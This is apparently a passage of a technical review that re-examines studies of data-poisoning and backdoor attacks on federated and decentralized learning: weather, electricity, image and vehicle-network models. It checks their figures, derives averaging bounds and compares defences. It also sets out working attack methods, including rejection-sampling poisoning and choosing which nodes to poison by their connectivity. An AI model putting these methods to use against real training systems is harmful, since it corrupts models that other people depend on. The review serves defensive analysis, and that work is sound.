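For the bias attack, these error figures and the reported bias cannot both be right. The run has a mean bias of −1.745 K and a mean absolute error of 1.597 K, but a mean absolute error can never be smaller than the absolute value of the mean bias. In the other five bias runs, the mean squared error is within 0.3 of 4.12 plus the square of the mean bias, a sum that comes to about 7.2 for this run. Somebody probably copied the error figures from the patch run, whose small bias of +0.21 K is consistent with them.

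The duplication weakens Chichifoi and colleagues' conclusion that the bias attack does more damage when it starts early. The pattern still holds for three and five regions, but the strongest contrast, 7.74 against 4.46 for one region, disappears.

For the patch attack, Chichifoi and colleagues report that an early attack does less damage than a late one when few regions are poisoned. They suggest that honest clients have more rounds to dilute an early attack. The evidence is two comparisons. With three regions poisoned, the errors are 4.74 and 4.76, a negligible difference between single runs. With one region poisoned, they are 4.27 and 4.46, but the second number belongs to the duplicated pair. The explanation also seems to require that the attack stops. The experiments vary only the round in which poisoning begins, and if poisoning then continues to the end, an early attack leaves no clean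 rounds for recovery.

A revision posted on 16 December 2025, one day after the first version, did not fix these problems. The abstract also does not match the results. It gives a shift of up to −1.7 K from one client, while the table gives −1.88 K, and it says the patch attack more than tripled the error, which rose 5.4-fold in the results. Chichifoi and colleagues say their code is on GitHub. Rerunning the single-region bias attack and printing each region's bias after each round would probably show what went wrong.

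### What is left of the threshold

The damage from five patched regions is the most believable result, because three runs, with an early start, a late start and a trimmed mean, all gave errors between 20 and 22.5. The early run's error is also consistent with its map, which was about 1.1 K too warm on average. If nearly all of that warming is inside the patch, the forecasts there are about 12 K too high, which accounts for most of the added squared error.

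The weak effect of one or three patched regions under plain averaging is also plausible, but the very different results of the trimmed runs make it less convincing. The saturation of the bias attack and both conclusions about the trimmed mean need to be replicated before they are accepted.

Even the believable result is weak evidence about the error at a single target, because the average includes the five poisoned regions, which could account for the whole increase. If the true temperature in the corner is around 10 °C, a complete 45 °C patch adds about 120 to the squared error of one region. The attack raised the average by 18, or 162 summed over the nine regions, so a partly learned patch in the five poisoned regions would be enough to explain the increase, even if the four honest regions were unharmed. All regions use the same model, but its input map differs from region to region, so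 it may produce the patch in some regions and not in others.

The experiment also does not test the abstract's claim that spatial dependence in weather data amplifies the attack, because it includes no comparison with data that lack such dependence. The server sends the same model to regions near a poisoned one and far from it, so the poison cannot reach nearby regions first.

### Errors at buildings with clean data

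Better evidence about clients whose own data are clean comes from a study of electricity forecasting, *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues, 2026). The study used half-hourly meter readings from 20 Australian homes to predict electricity demand, solar generation and net demand (demand minus solar). The researchers grouped the homes at random into clusters of two, poisoned one home in each cluster, and reported the error separately for the unpoisoned homes.

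The attacker adds noise to the past energy readings that the model takes as input, but doesn't change the values to be predicted. The noise is either random or computed. To compute the noise, the attacker trains a stand-in forecaster on clean data from the poisoned building, then trains a second network to produce the bounded noise that raises the stand-in's error most. Unlike the attack by Sun and colleagues, this one doesn't require the target's data.

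The table gives the rise in RMSE at the untouched buildings for the strongest noise, compared with a clean run in clusters of two.

| Forecast | Random noise, clusters of 2 | Random noise, clusters of 5 | Computed noise, clusters of 2 | Computed noise, clusters of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand | 20% | 3% | 46% | 1% |
| Solar | 41% | 19% | 131% | 35% |
| Net demand | 27% | 6% | 27% | 9% |

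A 131% rise in RMSE means that the mean squared error grew to 5.4 times its original value, the same increase as with five patched regions in the weather study. Here the whole rise occurred at buildings with clean data, and computed noise raised the error at 97% of them.

Poisoning harmed forecasts for the untouched buildings about as much as for the poisoned ones, both for solar (131% against 128%) and for demand (46% against 48%). Indirect attacks were far weaker in multi-task learning, where nodes keep their own models. Here the buildings in a cluster share one model, and the poisoned building supplies half of it.

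Sievers and colleagues think solar forecasts are the most vulnerable because solar output follows similar patterns at every building, so noise computed at one building transfers easily to others. Household demand is more erratic. Computed noise raised solar error less in a network that blends the outputs of several small specialist networks (109%) than in a plain network (152%).

More noise usually raised the error more. For solar forecasts, computed noise at one third, two thirds and full strength raised the RMSE by 41%, 93% and 131%. For net demand, the same strengths raised it by 25%, 49% and only 27%, although the error at the poisoned buildings rose by 59% at full strength. Sievers and colleagues do not explain why the overall increase was smaller at full strength than at two thirds.

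Moving from clusters of two to clusters of five cuts the poisoned share from a half to a fifth, and the damage shrinks in every column. Part of the improvement may be unrelated to the attack, because every result is compared with the clean run in clusters of two, and a model trained on five buildings might be better than one trained on two even with clean data. The damage to demand forecasts almost disappears, but this is therefore weaker evidence for dilution than it seems.

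Poisoning the data for part of the day can also raise the error at other times. In a separate backdoor experiment, the attacker altered only the readings between 10:30 and 12:30. Computed noise raised the solar error at untouched buildings by 48% in those two hours and by 25% in the other hours. The demand error rose by 9% and 2%, respectively.

Sievers and colleagues also tried giving less weight to building models that had a high loss on trusted validation data. Against computed noise, this cut the rise in solar error from 131% to 2%. Against random noise, it cut the rise in solar error from 41% to 17% and the rise in demand error only from 20% to 17%.

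The most effective single measure for the solar and net demand forecasts was to let each untouched building continue training the shared model on its own clean data. Under computed noise, this made the solar error 2% lower than in the clean run, the demand error 11% lower and the net demand error 13% lower. But the clean run had no extra local training, and Sievers and colleagues do not report what such training achieves without an attack. The benefit of fitting the model to one building may therefore hide some remaining damage from the poison.

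## Label flipping as the share of malicious clients grows

The attackers in the weather and electricity studies altered measurements. In classification tasks, an attacker can flip labels instead. Experimenters have varied the share of label-flipping clients in finer steps than the weather study, which used one, three or five malicious regions.

In these experiments, all clients share one model, and the experimenters measure its error on a common test set, either over all classes or over the attacked class alone. The error on the attacked class is close to the error at a target node whose data belong mostly to that class, but neither figure directly measures the error at a target node.

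### Dogs relabelled as cats

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) divided the training images at random among 50 clients. The server picked five clients in each of 200 rounds. Between 2% and 50% of the clients were malicious and relabelled all their images of one class as another. On the CIFAR-10 photos, they relabelled dogs as cats, aeroplanes as birds or cars as trucks. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing, they relabelled shirts as T-shirts, trousers as dresses or coats as shirts.

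The table shows the drop in the attacked class's recall for three of these pairs, in percentage points averaged over ten runs. Recall is the percentage of a class's test images that the model labels correctly.

| Malicious clients | Dog to cat | Trousers to dress | Shirt to T-shirt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
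| 30% | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| 50% | 69.2 | 42.0 | 43.4 |

A single malicious client (2%) has no clear effect. When 40% of clients are malicious, the model classifies no dogs correctly, but overall accuracy falls only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of the test set, so losing all 69 points of dog recall can lower accuracy by at most 6.9 points. The model also classifies more cats correctly, because it is now more likely to output "cat" for ambiguous images. In a milder attack, dog recall fell by 6.1 points while cat recall rose by 3.0, and the other eight classes barely changed. If gains on cats also offset about half the loss in the stronger attack, accuracy should fall by about 3.5 points, close to the reported 3.9.

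For a single node, the damage depends on which classes the node meets. If $\pi_i(c)$ is the share of class $c$ in node $i$'s validation data and $r_c$ is the model's recall for that class, the node's error rate is roughly

$$\text{err}_i = \sum_c \pi_i(c)\,(1 - r_c)$$

With 40% malicious clients, the error at a node that has only pictures of dogs would rise from about 31% to 100%, while the error at a node with neither dogs nor cats would barely change. Tolpegin and colleagues call their attack targeted because it concentrates on one class, but for the node with only dogs it amounts to denial of service.

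Relabelling aeroplanes as birds usually did more harm than relabelling dogs as cats, even though a clean model misclassified 200 test dogs as cats and only 16 aeroplanes as birds. The researchers had expected the classes that a clean model often confuses to be the easiest to attack.

### Who takes part in the last rounds

Tolpegin and colleagues also tested attacks that lasted for only part of training. When malicious clients took part only before round 75, recall dropped but recovered soon after they left. A few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to converge but still reached the usual recall. When malicious clients joined only from round 75 onwards, recall swung widely from round to round, and the final model could be much worse than a clean one.

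The damage depended largely on whether malicious clients took part in the last few rounds. In the dog-to-cat attack, final recall averaged 57.5% when at least one malicious client took part in the last round and 73.1% when none did. For coats relabelled as shirts, the figures were 51.5% and 89.6%. Across the three class pairs in each dataset, the gap averaged 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on Fashion-MNIST.

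If five of 50 clients are malicious and each round selects five clients, a round has a 42% chance of including at least one malicious client. Each malicious client selected supplies a fifth of that round's average, even though malicious clients make up only a tenth of the population. An attacker can improve these odds by keeping devices plugged in and online while honest users are carrying their phones around. With at least 10% malicious clients, keeping malicious devices available in this way from round 75 onwards could lower recall by more than 20 points.

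The poisoning in the weather study apparently never stopped, so its results don't contradict the recovery that Tolpegin and colleagues saw. In a network where every neighbour takes part in every round, a target never gets a round without poisoning by chance, so the effect can't fade until the attacker stops.

Tolpegin and colleagues propose that the server look for malicious clients by comparing the clients' updates. The server takes the parameters in each update that feed the output for the suspected class, reduces them to two numbers and plots them. The malicious updates formed a separate cluster even when only 2% of clients were malicious. However, the honest clients all had random samples of the same data, which makes their updates unusually similar. Honest clients with different data would be harder to tell from malicious ones.

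### How many clients an attacker could control

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that shares like these are unrealistic for large systems. Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of its clients. Phones cost about $25 each, and a network of hacked phones would have to evade malware scanners and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone able to run such a network could make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

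Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit on malicious clients at about 0.1% of all clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, the stronger attack, which requires breaking into the device. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks typically assumed 20% to 50%, in systems of 50 to 100 clients.

They then tested attacks at these shares on three datasets: handwritten characters (FEMNIST), photos (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase). The attacks aimed to lower accuracy on all classes. The server took a plain average of the clients' updates, with no defence.

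| Data | Number of clients | Clean accuracy | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These numbers give only a rough idea of the damage. Elsewhere in the paper, the FEMNIST losses are about five points for data poisoning and two for model poisoning, which reverses their order. And 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the CIFAR-10 figure for model poisoning can't come from a fixed group of whole clients.

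The main protection is the random selection of clients, which also made the last rounds so important for Tolpegin and colleagues. On FEMNIST, the server picks 50 of 34,000 clients per round. If 0.1% are compromised, only about one round in twenty includes any of them, and honest clients can repair the damage in the other nineteen.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also measure damage in a way that favours the defender. They compare the highest accuracy reached in any round with and without the attack, so a bad final round doesn't count. That is reasonable if the operator has clean test data and keeps the best model, but an operator who deploys the final round's model may get lower accuracy.

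The attackers in these tests also padded each compromised client's dataset with noisy copies of relabelled examples, up to 20,000 for FEMNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10, where an ordinary client has about 20 and 50 examples respectively. Training on more of these examples produces a larger update, which shifts the average more. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how much data each client may use, and describe this as highly effective against data poisoning.

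The limit probably helps, but the evidence for it is inconsistent. On FEMNIST, the reported loss is about five points when 0.1% of clients have 20,000 poisoned examples each. In the experiment that varies dataset size, the loss is described as negligible for up to 1% of clients with 1,000 times the normal amount, which is also about 20,000 examples.

Much of Shejwalkar and colleagues' disagreement with Tolpegin and colleagues is about how an attacker gets clients. Tolpegin and colleagues allow for an attacker who adds their own devices or bribes honest participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already keeps out fake accounts, and argue that an operator who can't should fix that before using federated learning. If an attacker can easily add fake clients, the estimate of 0.1% no longer holds.

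The estimate also depends on the size of the system. One poisoned region was 11% of the weather network, and one poisoned home was half of its cluster in the electricity study. But Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning had no effect in federations of 50 organisations, such as banks or hospitals. In those tests the attacker controlled a small percentage of the organisations' customers. Either these customers were concentrated in a few organisations, which left the others with clean data, or they were spread evenly and outweighed by the many honest customers in each organisation.

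On a graph, a target can face a high local contamination rate even when the global rate is tiny. In a network of 10,000 nodes, an attacker with ten nodes controls 0.1% of them. If those ten include all four of a target's neighbours, the local rate is 80%, counting the target itself. A random set of hacked phones is unlikely to produce this pattern, but an attacker with a specific target would look for it.

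### Half the clients, a fifth of the circles

Because Tolpegin and colleagues divided the images at random, 30% of the clients always held about 30% of the dogs. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of the number of malicious clients from the effect of the amount of relabelled data. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) used clients with very different data in *Federated Art Chase*, a summer school tutorial, so their results distinguish the two effects.

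Perifanis and Pavlidis used a network that recognises quick sketches of ten things, including circles, stars and donuts. They first trained it centrally until it was 97.5% accurate. Ten clients then trained only its last layer for 50 rounds. All ten took part in every round, and the server weighted them by their number of examples. The malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts.

| Malicious clients | Their share of all training data | Circles relabelled | Test circles called donuts | Overall accuracy |
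| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% |

Three malicious clients did some damage because they happened to have 888 of the 1,381 training circles, while five with half of all the data did none. Perifanis and Pavlidis picked the malicious clients at random for each run, and only one client was in both groups. The counts imply that this client had at most 265 circles, so the other two clients in the group of three had at least 623, or 45% of all training circles. An attacker who knew this could do far more damage with those two clients than with the group of five.

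The fourth column gives the error on one class, and the overall accuracy again reflects little of the damage. When all clients were malicious, the model misclassified nearly every circle but still labelled 88% of the test sketches correctly.

Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting once, so another random division of the data might give a quite different number. Still, the rise from 0.6% to 12.6% means 63 misread circles instead of 3, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the test circles had also been in the data for the central training, which may have made the attack less effective on them.

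### Why averaging follows the relabelled data

Suppose each client takes a single gradient step from the same global model. Client $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ examples, its loss $L_k$ is the average over them, and the server gives it the weight $n_k/n$. The averaged step then follows the gradient

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\nabla L_k(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{all examples}} \nabla \ell(w; x, y)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The client sizes cancel, and every example counts equally wherever it is stored. The model changes exactly as if the server had pooled all the data, and the number of malicious clients no longer appears in the formula. Real clients take many steps between averages, so this is only an approximation.

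Now suppose that a share $s$ of all circles carries the label "donut". If the model can't tell the relabelled circles from the others, its average loss on a circle is

$$-(1-s)\log p_{\text{circle}} - s\log p_{\text{donut}}$$

where the two $p$'s are the probabilities that it gives to each label. The loss is smallest when $p_{\text{donut}} = s$, so a fully trained model calls a circle a donut only when $s$ exceeds one half. That fits the lack of any effect at 21% and the damage at 64%.

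It does not explain why the damage at 64% was so small, since a fully trained model should then misclassify nearly all circles. The attack's effect was still growing slowly when training ended, from 11.8% at round 40 to 12.6% at round 50. The clients' circles were also unusual, because Perifanis and Pavlidis had given the clients the sketches that were hardest for the central model to classify, while the test set contained ordinary ones.

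Ambiguous images should flip earlier. Take a picture that would be a dog with probability $q$ and a cat otherwise, given clean labels. After a share $s$ of dogs has become cats, "cat" is the likelier label once

$$s > 1 - \frac{1}{2q}$$

The threshold is 50% for a picture that is certainly a dog, but only 29% for one with $q = 0.7$. This helps explain why dog recall fell steadily as the malicious share rose from 10% to 30%, well before malicious clients were a majority. It can't explain why recall reached zero at 40%, because the model should still have classified dog pictures with $q$ above 0.83 correctly.

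With a plain average over clients, as in Jung's version of federated averaging, the sizes don't cancel. Each example at client $k$ then has a weight proportional to $1/n_k$, so examples at small clients count for more. If client $k$ has $c_k$ circles, the share that matters is

$$s = \frac{\sum_{k\ \text{malicious}} c_k/n_k}{\sum_{k} c_k/n_k}$$

An attacker then does best with clients whose data are mostly circles, even if they have few examples. The same is true of GTVMin with a very large $\alpha$, because GTVMin adds up each node's average loss. With a smaller $\alpha$, the target's own clean labels count for more in its model. Label poisoning without a server therefore needs separate treatment.

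Correctly labelled circles from honest clients limit the effect of the relabelled ones. An attack needs much less poisoned data when honest clients have no correctly labelled examples of the same kind. In a backdoor attack with the same ten clients, the malicious clients added a small white pattern to some of their sketches and labelled them as donuts. No honest client had sketches with the pattern and the right label. Although only 6.8% of all training sketches were altered, the model classified 22% of non-donut test sketches as donuts when they carried the pattern.

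El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini (2026), in *Poison to Detect*, use this dilution to test whether the server is averaging honestly. A client flips the labels of a few of its own rarest examples, trains on them and waits for the new global model. If the server averages honestly, the other clients' data should largely erase the effect of the flipped labels. If the global model reproduces those labels almost as well as the client's own model does, the server may be sending that client a model built mainly from its own updates. The paper's client-side tests caught such servers within one or two rounds, with F1 scores of up to 0.7, so they still made a fair number of mistakes.

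The server can also stop weighting clients by the size of their datasets. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested FLTrust, a rule for a server that has some clean data, here 1,000 sketches. In each round the server trains on these sketches, scores every client by how closely its update points in the same direction as the server's, and rescales all updates to the same length. With three malicious clients, this cut their combined weight from 34% to 19% and the share of circles misclassified as donuts from 12.6% to 0.8%. The server's sketches came from the same source as the test set, which favours the defence. When every client was malicious, the rule made no difference.

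### A bound that holds for any learning method

An attacker doesn't need wrong labels to do harm. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, prove that poisoning can raise the probability of any bad outcome that already has some chance of happening. The outcome could be a wrong answer on one test example, or a validation error above some limit at a chosen node. If it has probability $\mu$ without an attack, and the attacker may corrupt $k$ of $m$ parties, then some attack raises the probability to at least about

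$$\mu^{\,1 - p\,k/m}$$

The number $p$ measures the attacker's control over each corrupted party, from 0 (none) to 1 (full control). Whatever that party has sent so far, the distribution of its next message may differ from the honest one by at most $p$ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An attacker can stay within this limit by tampering with each message with probability $p$ and otherwise leaving it unchanged.

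For example, suppose there is a 5% chance that training produces an unacceptable model. An attacker with full control of a fifth of the parties can raise that chance to $0.05^{0.8}$, or about 9%. If the attacker controls only half of each corrupted party's messages, it rises to 6.7%. In an example from Mahloujifar and colleagues, an attacker who corrupts half of the parties raises a probability from 1% to 10%. If the attacker corrupts 0.1% of the parties, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, the guaranteed rise is from 5% to 5.02%.

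The attack works by selection. Whenever a corrupted party has to send an example, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw an example from the party's honest distribution.
2. Simulate the rest of the training with random data for everyone.
3. If the simulated run ends in the bad outcome, send the example.
4. Otherwise, discard it and start again.

Every example sent is genuine and correctly labelled, but the attacker has selected it for the harm it is likely to do.

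A short calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Let $\mu_i$ be the probability of the bad outcome given the first $i$ of $n$ messages, so that $\mu_0 = \mu$ and, in every run that ends badly, $\mu_n = 1$. Selecting message $i$ in this way multiplies its probability by $\mu_i/\mu_{i-1}$. Now let the attacker corrupt $k$ parties at random and tamper with each of their messages with probability $p$. Each message then falls into the set $S$ of tampered messages with probability $q = pk/m$. Averaged over $S$, the attack multiplies the probability of a given bad run by

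$$\mathbb E_S \prod_{i \in S} \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_{i-1}} \;\ge\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_{i-1}}\right)^{q} = \mu^{-q}$$

The inequality holds because an arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean. In the last step, neighbouring factors cancel and leave $(\mu_n/\mu_0)^q$. The bad runs had total probability $\mu$ before the attack, so they now have at least $\mu \cdot \mu^{-q} = \mu^{1-q}$. At least one choice of $k$ parties must do at least as well as this average.

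No better bound can hold for every learning method. Suppose each party sends one message, and the model fails only if all $m$ messages are unlucky, each independently with probability $\mu^{1/m}$. An attacker who fully controls $k$ parties can make their messages unlucky but can't influence the rest, so the model fails with probability exactly $\mu^{1-k/m}$. The formal theorem in an earlier version, *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), gives a larger increase in the probability of a wrong answer on a single test example, to $\mu + (pk/m)(1-\mu)$. In the example above, that would be 24% instead of 9%, but the one-message case rules out this larger increase.

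To simulate the rest of the training, the attacker needs samples from the data distribution of every party, including the honest ones, but not their actual data. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend this strong assumption by analogy with cryptography, where a system should withstand an attacker who knows everything that might leak.

The theorem has a more serious gap for a target node with clean data, because the $k$ corrupted parties may include the target. If the nodes train alone, with $\alpha = 0$ in GTVMin, the theorem still holds for the error at the target, but only because the attacker can corrupt the target's own data. Poisoning any other node would not change that error.

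## Vehicle networks and the choice of which nodes are poisoned

Without a server, nodes average only with their neighbours, so the damage may depend on both how many nodes an attacker corrupts and which ones. Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, varied both in a simulated network of moving cars. Two other groups have studied the choice of nodes by itself, mostly on fixed graphs.

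### Flipped labels on the road

The cars broadcast safety messages that give their position, speed and heading, and each car trains a small neural network to recognise malicious ones. The malicious messages are part of a flooding attack on the network, which is separate from the poisoning attack on the classifier.

The messages come from VeReMi Extension, a public collection of simulated traffic. Of the 100 cars, 94 have data, each with 86 to 2,514 training messages. Each car averages its model with those of the cars in range, so its neighbours change as the cars move.

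Compared with training alone, exchanging models raises the cars' average accuracy from 68.1% to 80.0% and the lowest accuracy of any car from 47.2% to 70.4%. Demir and colleagues probably tested every model on the same 1,000 messages, because the minimum accuracies are all whole tenths of a percent and no car has more than 114 test messages of its own.

The attacker poisons 25, 47 or 70 cars by flipping each of their training labels with a given probability. Demir and colleagues first chose the cars that learn best alone, because some of the others do worse than guessing, so flipping their labels might improve their accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the worst car's accuracy in brackets.

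| Poisoned cars | 25% of labels flipped | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 of 94 | 76.9 (68.7) | 75.3 (67.8) | 74.4 (64.2) | 73.8 (64.8) |
| 47 of 94 | 75.8 (68.7) | 73.1 (62.7) | 73.1 (53.2) | 66.2 (41.9) |
| 70 of 94 | 75.4 (68.7) | 71.7 (59.4) | 62.3 (46.8) | 53.1 (31.5) |

The average follows the total number of flipped labels fairly closely. Flipping all the labels at 25 cars does about as much harm as flipping half the labels at 47 (73.8% and 73.1%). The steep losses begin when about half of all labels in the network are wrong, which is consistent with the averaging argument for label flipping.

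With two classes, flipping every label reverses the pattern in the data but does not remove it. Demir and colleagues describe the average accuracy of 53.1% in the last cell as essentially random guessing, but the worst car is at 31.5%, well below chance. That car must have learned a partly reversed rule, while others still did better than the average, so the average is a poor guide to the accuracy at any one target.

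### What an outsider could see

An attacker would rarely know how well each car learns alone. Demir and colleagues therefore also chose cars by three time-averaged measures of connectivity, which they think an attacker may be able to observe over the air. The table compares the choices when the attacker flips all labels.

| Cars chosen by | 25 cars | 47 cars | 70 cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy when training alone | 73.8 (64.8) | 66.2 (41.9) | 53.1 (31.5) |
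| Number of incoming links | 72.0 (47.8) | 64.1 (34.5) | 53.6 (31.9) |
| Size of the connected group around the car | 70.1 (39.0) | 61.0 (32.3) | 54.7 (29.7) |
| Share of time with at least one link | 73.2 (67.3) | 64.3 (44.1) | 54.0 (31.1) |

When 25 or 47 cars were poisoned, choosing them by any of the three connectivity measures did slightly more damage than choosing them using inside knowledge of accuracy, and choosing by group size did the most. When the attacker flipped only half the labels, the averages for the four selection methods were within 2.5 points of each other. At 70 cars the choice can't matter much, because any two sets of 70 cars out of 94 share at least 46.

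Demir and colleagues did not test a random choice of cars, so we can't tell from their results how much an attacker gains by using any of the four criteria. An attacker near a car can count its neighbours, but measuring the group around it takes receivers across the whole area. The averages also cover the entire run, so an attacker who has to choose cars beforehand must predict the traffic, perhaps from the same commuters on earlier days. After choosing, the attacker still has to break in to change the labels.

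All these averages include the poisoned cars, but the clean cars lost accuracy too. When the attacker flipped all labels at the 25 cars with the most connected time, average accuracy across the 94 cars fell by 6.9 points, or 647 points in total. No car was above 86.4% before the attack or below 67.3% after it, so the poisoned cars can account for at most 25 × 19.1 = 478 points. The 69 clean cars must have lost the other 169, an average of at least 2.4 points each. If the poisoned cars started at the network average, the clean cars lost an average of nearly five points each. Demir and colleagues report no repeated runs, so a little of this loss could be due to chance.

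Jamming does less harm than poisoning. Average accuracy was 73.5% when the attacker cut the incoming links of the 47 best-connected cars, and 64.1% when it flipped all their labels instead. Jamming and poisoning the same cars usually gave a slightly higher average than poisoning alone, by up to 2.4 points. Demir and colleagues attribute this to jammed cars no longer spreading misleading models.

### A push towards "benign"

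The group's October 2025 follow-up, *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues), uses the same data. The attacker relabels malicious messages as benign, but never the reverse, because the goal is now to make cars miss real attacks. The table gives the results for the cars with the most links and corrects two rows of the published table that had two columns swapped.

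| Poisoned cars | Malicious labels flipped | Malicious messages called benign | Benign messages called malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 50% | 46.2% | 25.4% |
| 25 | 100% | 55.1% | 24.6% |
| 47 | 50% | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| 47 | 100% | 67.2% | 19.2% |
| 70 | 50% | 67.9% | 16.0% |
| 70 | 100% | 84.5% | 9.3% |

As the poisoning attack grows stronger, the cars miss more malicious messages but raise fewer false alarms. If malicious messages make up less than about 30% of a car's validation data, the drop in false alarms outweighs the rise in missed messages, and the strongest attack in the table gives a lower error than the weakest. Validation error is therefore a poor measure of this attack, which is not a denial-of-service attack.

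The table has no row for an unpoisoned network, so the full damage is unknown. When a car trained alone, the share of attacks it missed rose from 23% without poison to 100% with every malicious label flipped, because it then had no messages labelled malicious to learn from. In the network, other cars still supply messages with that label.

The swapped columns also led Demir and colleagues to conclude that choosing cars by their links misled the models most, and they tested their defence against backdoors on that case. With the columns corrected, choosing by group size did slightly more harm. The models then missed 64% of malicious messages on average, compared with 63% when cars were chosen by their links. Choosing by group size also did the most harm in the original study.

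Their defence against flipped labels runs on each car's own data before training. It reduces the 22 features of each message to two numbers, sorts the messages into two clusters, and treats a message labelled benign as poisoned if it lies closer to the centre of the malicious cluster. In a test on 1,582 samples, 443 of them poisoned, it caught 78% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 27% of the benign ones. If all the other samples were benign, the car would discard about 350 poisoned messages and 310 benign ones. Even so, detection of malicious messages improved by 23% on average.

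Those figures depend on the defender knowing the labels from before the attack well enough to place the two centres. The defence also has to run on the poisoned car itself. This is possible if the attacker has altered only the data, but a target can't use the defence to inspect its neighbours.

The newest work from largely the same group moves further from degrading accuracy in general. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) keep the labels unchanged and overwrite some features of 10% of the benign messages with extreme values typical of malicious ones. The cars then learn to accept malicious messages that carry those values. The attack becomes more successful as more cars are compromised, while accuracy on ordinary messages stays nearly constant. Sagduyu and colleagues say the attack has no explicit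 trigger, but they measure its success on test messages with the same values inserted, much as one would test a backdoor.

### Why a well-connected node counts for more

Suppose every node repeatedly replaces its model with the plain average of its own and its neighbours' models. Node $i$ has $d_i$ neighbours, so it gives each model in the average a weight of $1/(d_i+1)$. Now multiply each new model by $d_i+1$ and add up the results:

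$$\sum_i (d_i+1)\cdot\frac{1}{d_i+1}\sum_{j \,\in\, \mathcal N_i \cup \{i\}} w_j \;=\; \sum_j (d_j+1)\,w_j$$

The two sides are equal because node $j$ takes part in exactly $d_j+1$ averages, its own and one for each neighbour. Averaging therefore never changes this weighted sum. In a connected network with $N$ nodes and $E$ edges, all models approach a common value in which node $i$ has the weight

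$$\frac{d_i+1}{2E+N}$$

Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues (2026) show in *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning* that the same weight applies to what each node learns from its data between averages. In the fan graph, nine honest nodes form a line and one compromised node has an edge to each of them. The compromised node has 10/44 of the influence, or 23%, instead of the 10% it would have if all ten nodes had equal influence. An honest node at either end of the line has 7%.

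This advantage comes from the averaging weights, so the system's designer can remove it by changing them. If two neighbours $i$ and $j$ give each other the weight $1/(1+\max(d_i,d_j))$ and each node keeps the remaining weight for itself, every node has the same long-run influence of $1/N$. GTVMin with a very large $\alpha$ also counts every node's loss equally, however many edges the node has. A node's position can still matter with these averaging weights, because training stops after a limited number of rounds and the effect of poisoned data takes time to spread.

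### Chosen nodes against random ones

The obvious strategy for an attacker is to poison the most central nodes. Eigenvector centrality, a common measure, gives a node a high score if its neighbours also have high scores. The top nodes are therefore often close together, and several poisoned nodes may affect the same few neighbours.

Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, spread the attackers out instead. Their method gives each node a region made up of its nearest nodes in the graph, then picks attackers whose regions overlap as little as possible. A second version lets an attacker move to a more central neighbour. They tested both on networks that classify pictures of clothing, usually with five attackers among 25 nodes, and averaged accuracy over the honest nodes.

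The gap was clearest on geometric graphs, where nodes are scattered on a map and connected if they are within a certain distance of each other. In sparse ones, final accuracy was 20.6% with spread-out attackers, 21.4% with random ones and 34.3% with the most central ones. Spread-out attackers lowered final accuracy by less than a percentage point more than random ones, but they worked faster, and the accuracy lost over the whole run was 17% greater. At medium density, random placement was slightly more effective.

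On graphs where every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge, all strategies did about equally well. On sparse graphs with a few large hubs, choosing the central nodes worked best, with a final accuracy of 19.3% compared with 21.1% for random nodes. Piaseczny and colleagues also report an advantage of 679% over the next best strategy, for two attackers among 25 nodes. That figure is a ratio of accumulated losses, so it probably means the other strategies had almost no effect.

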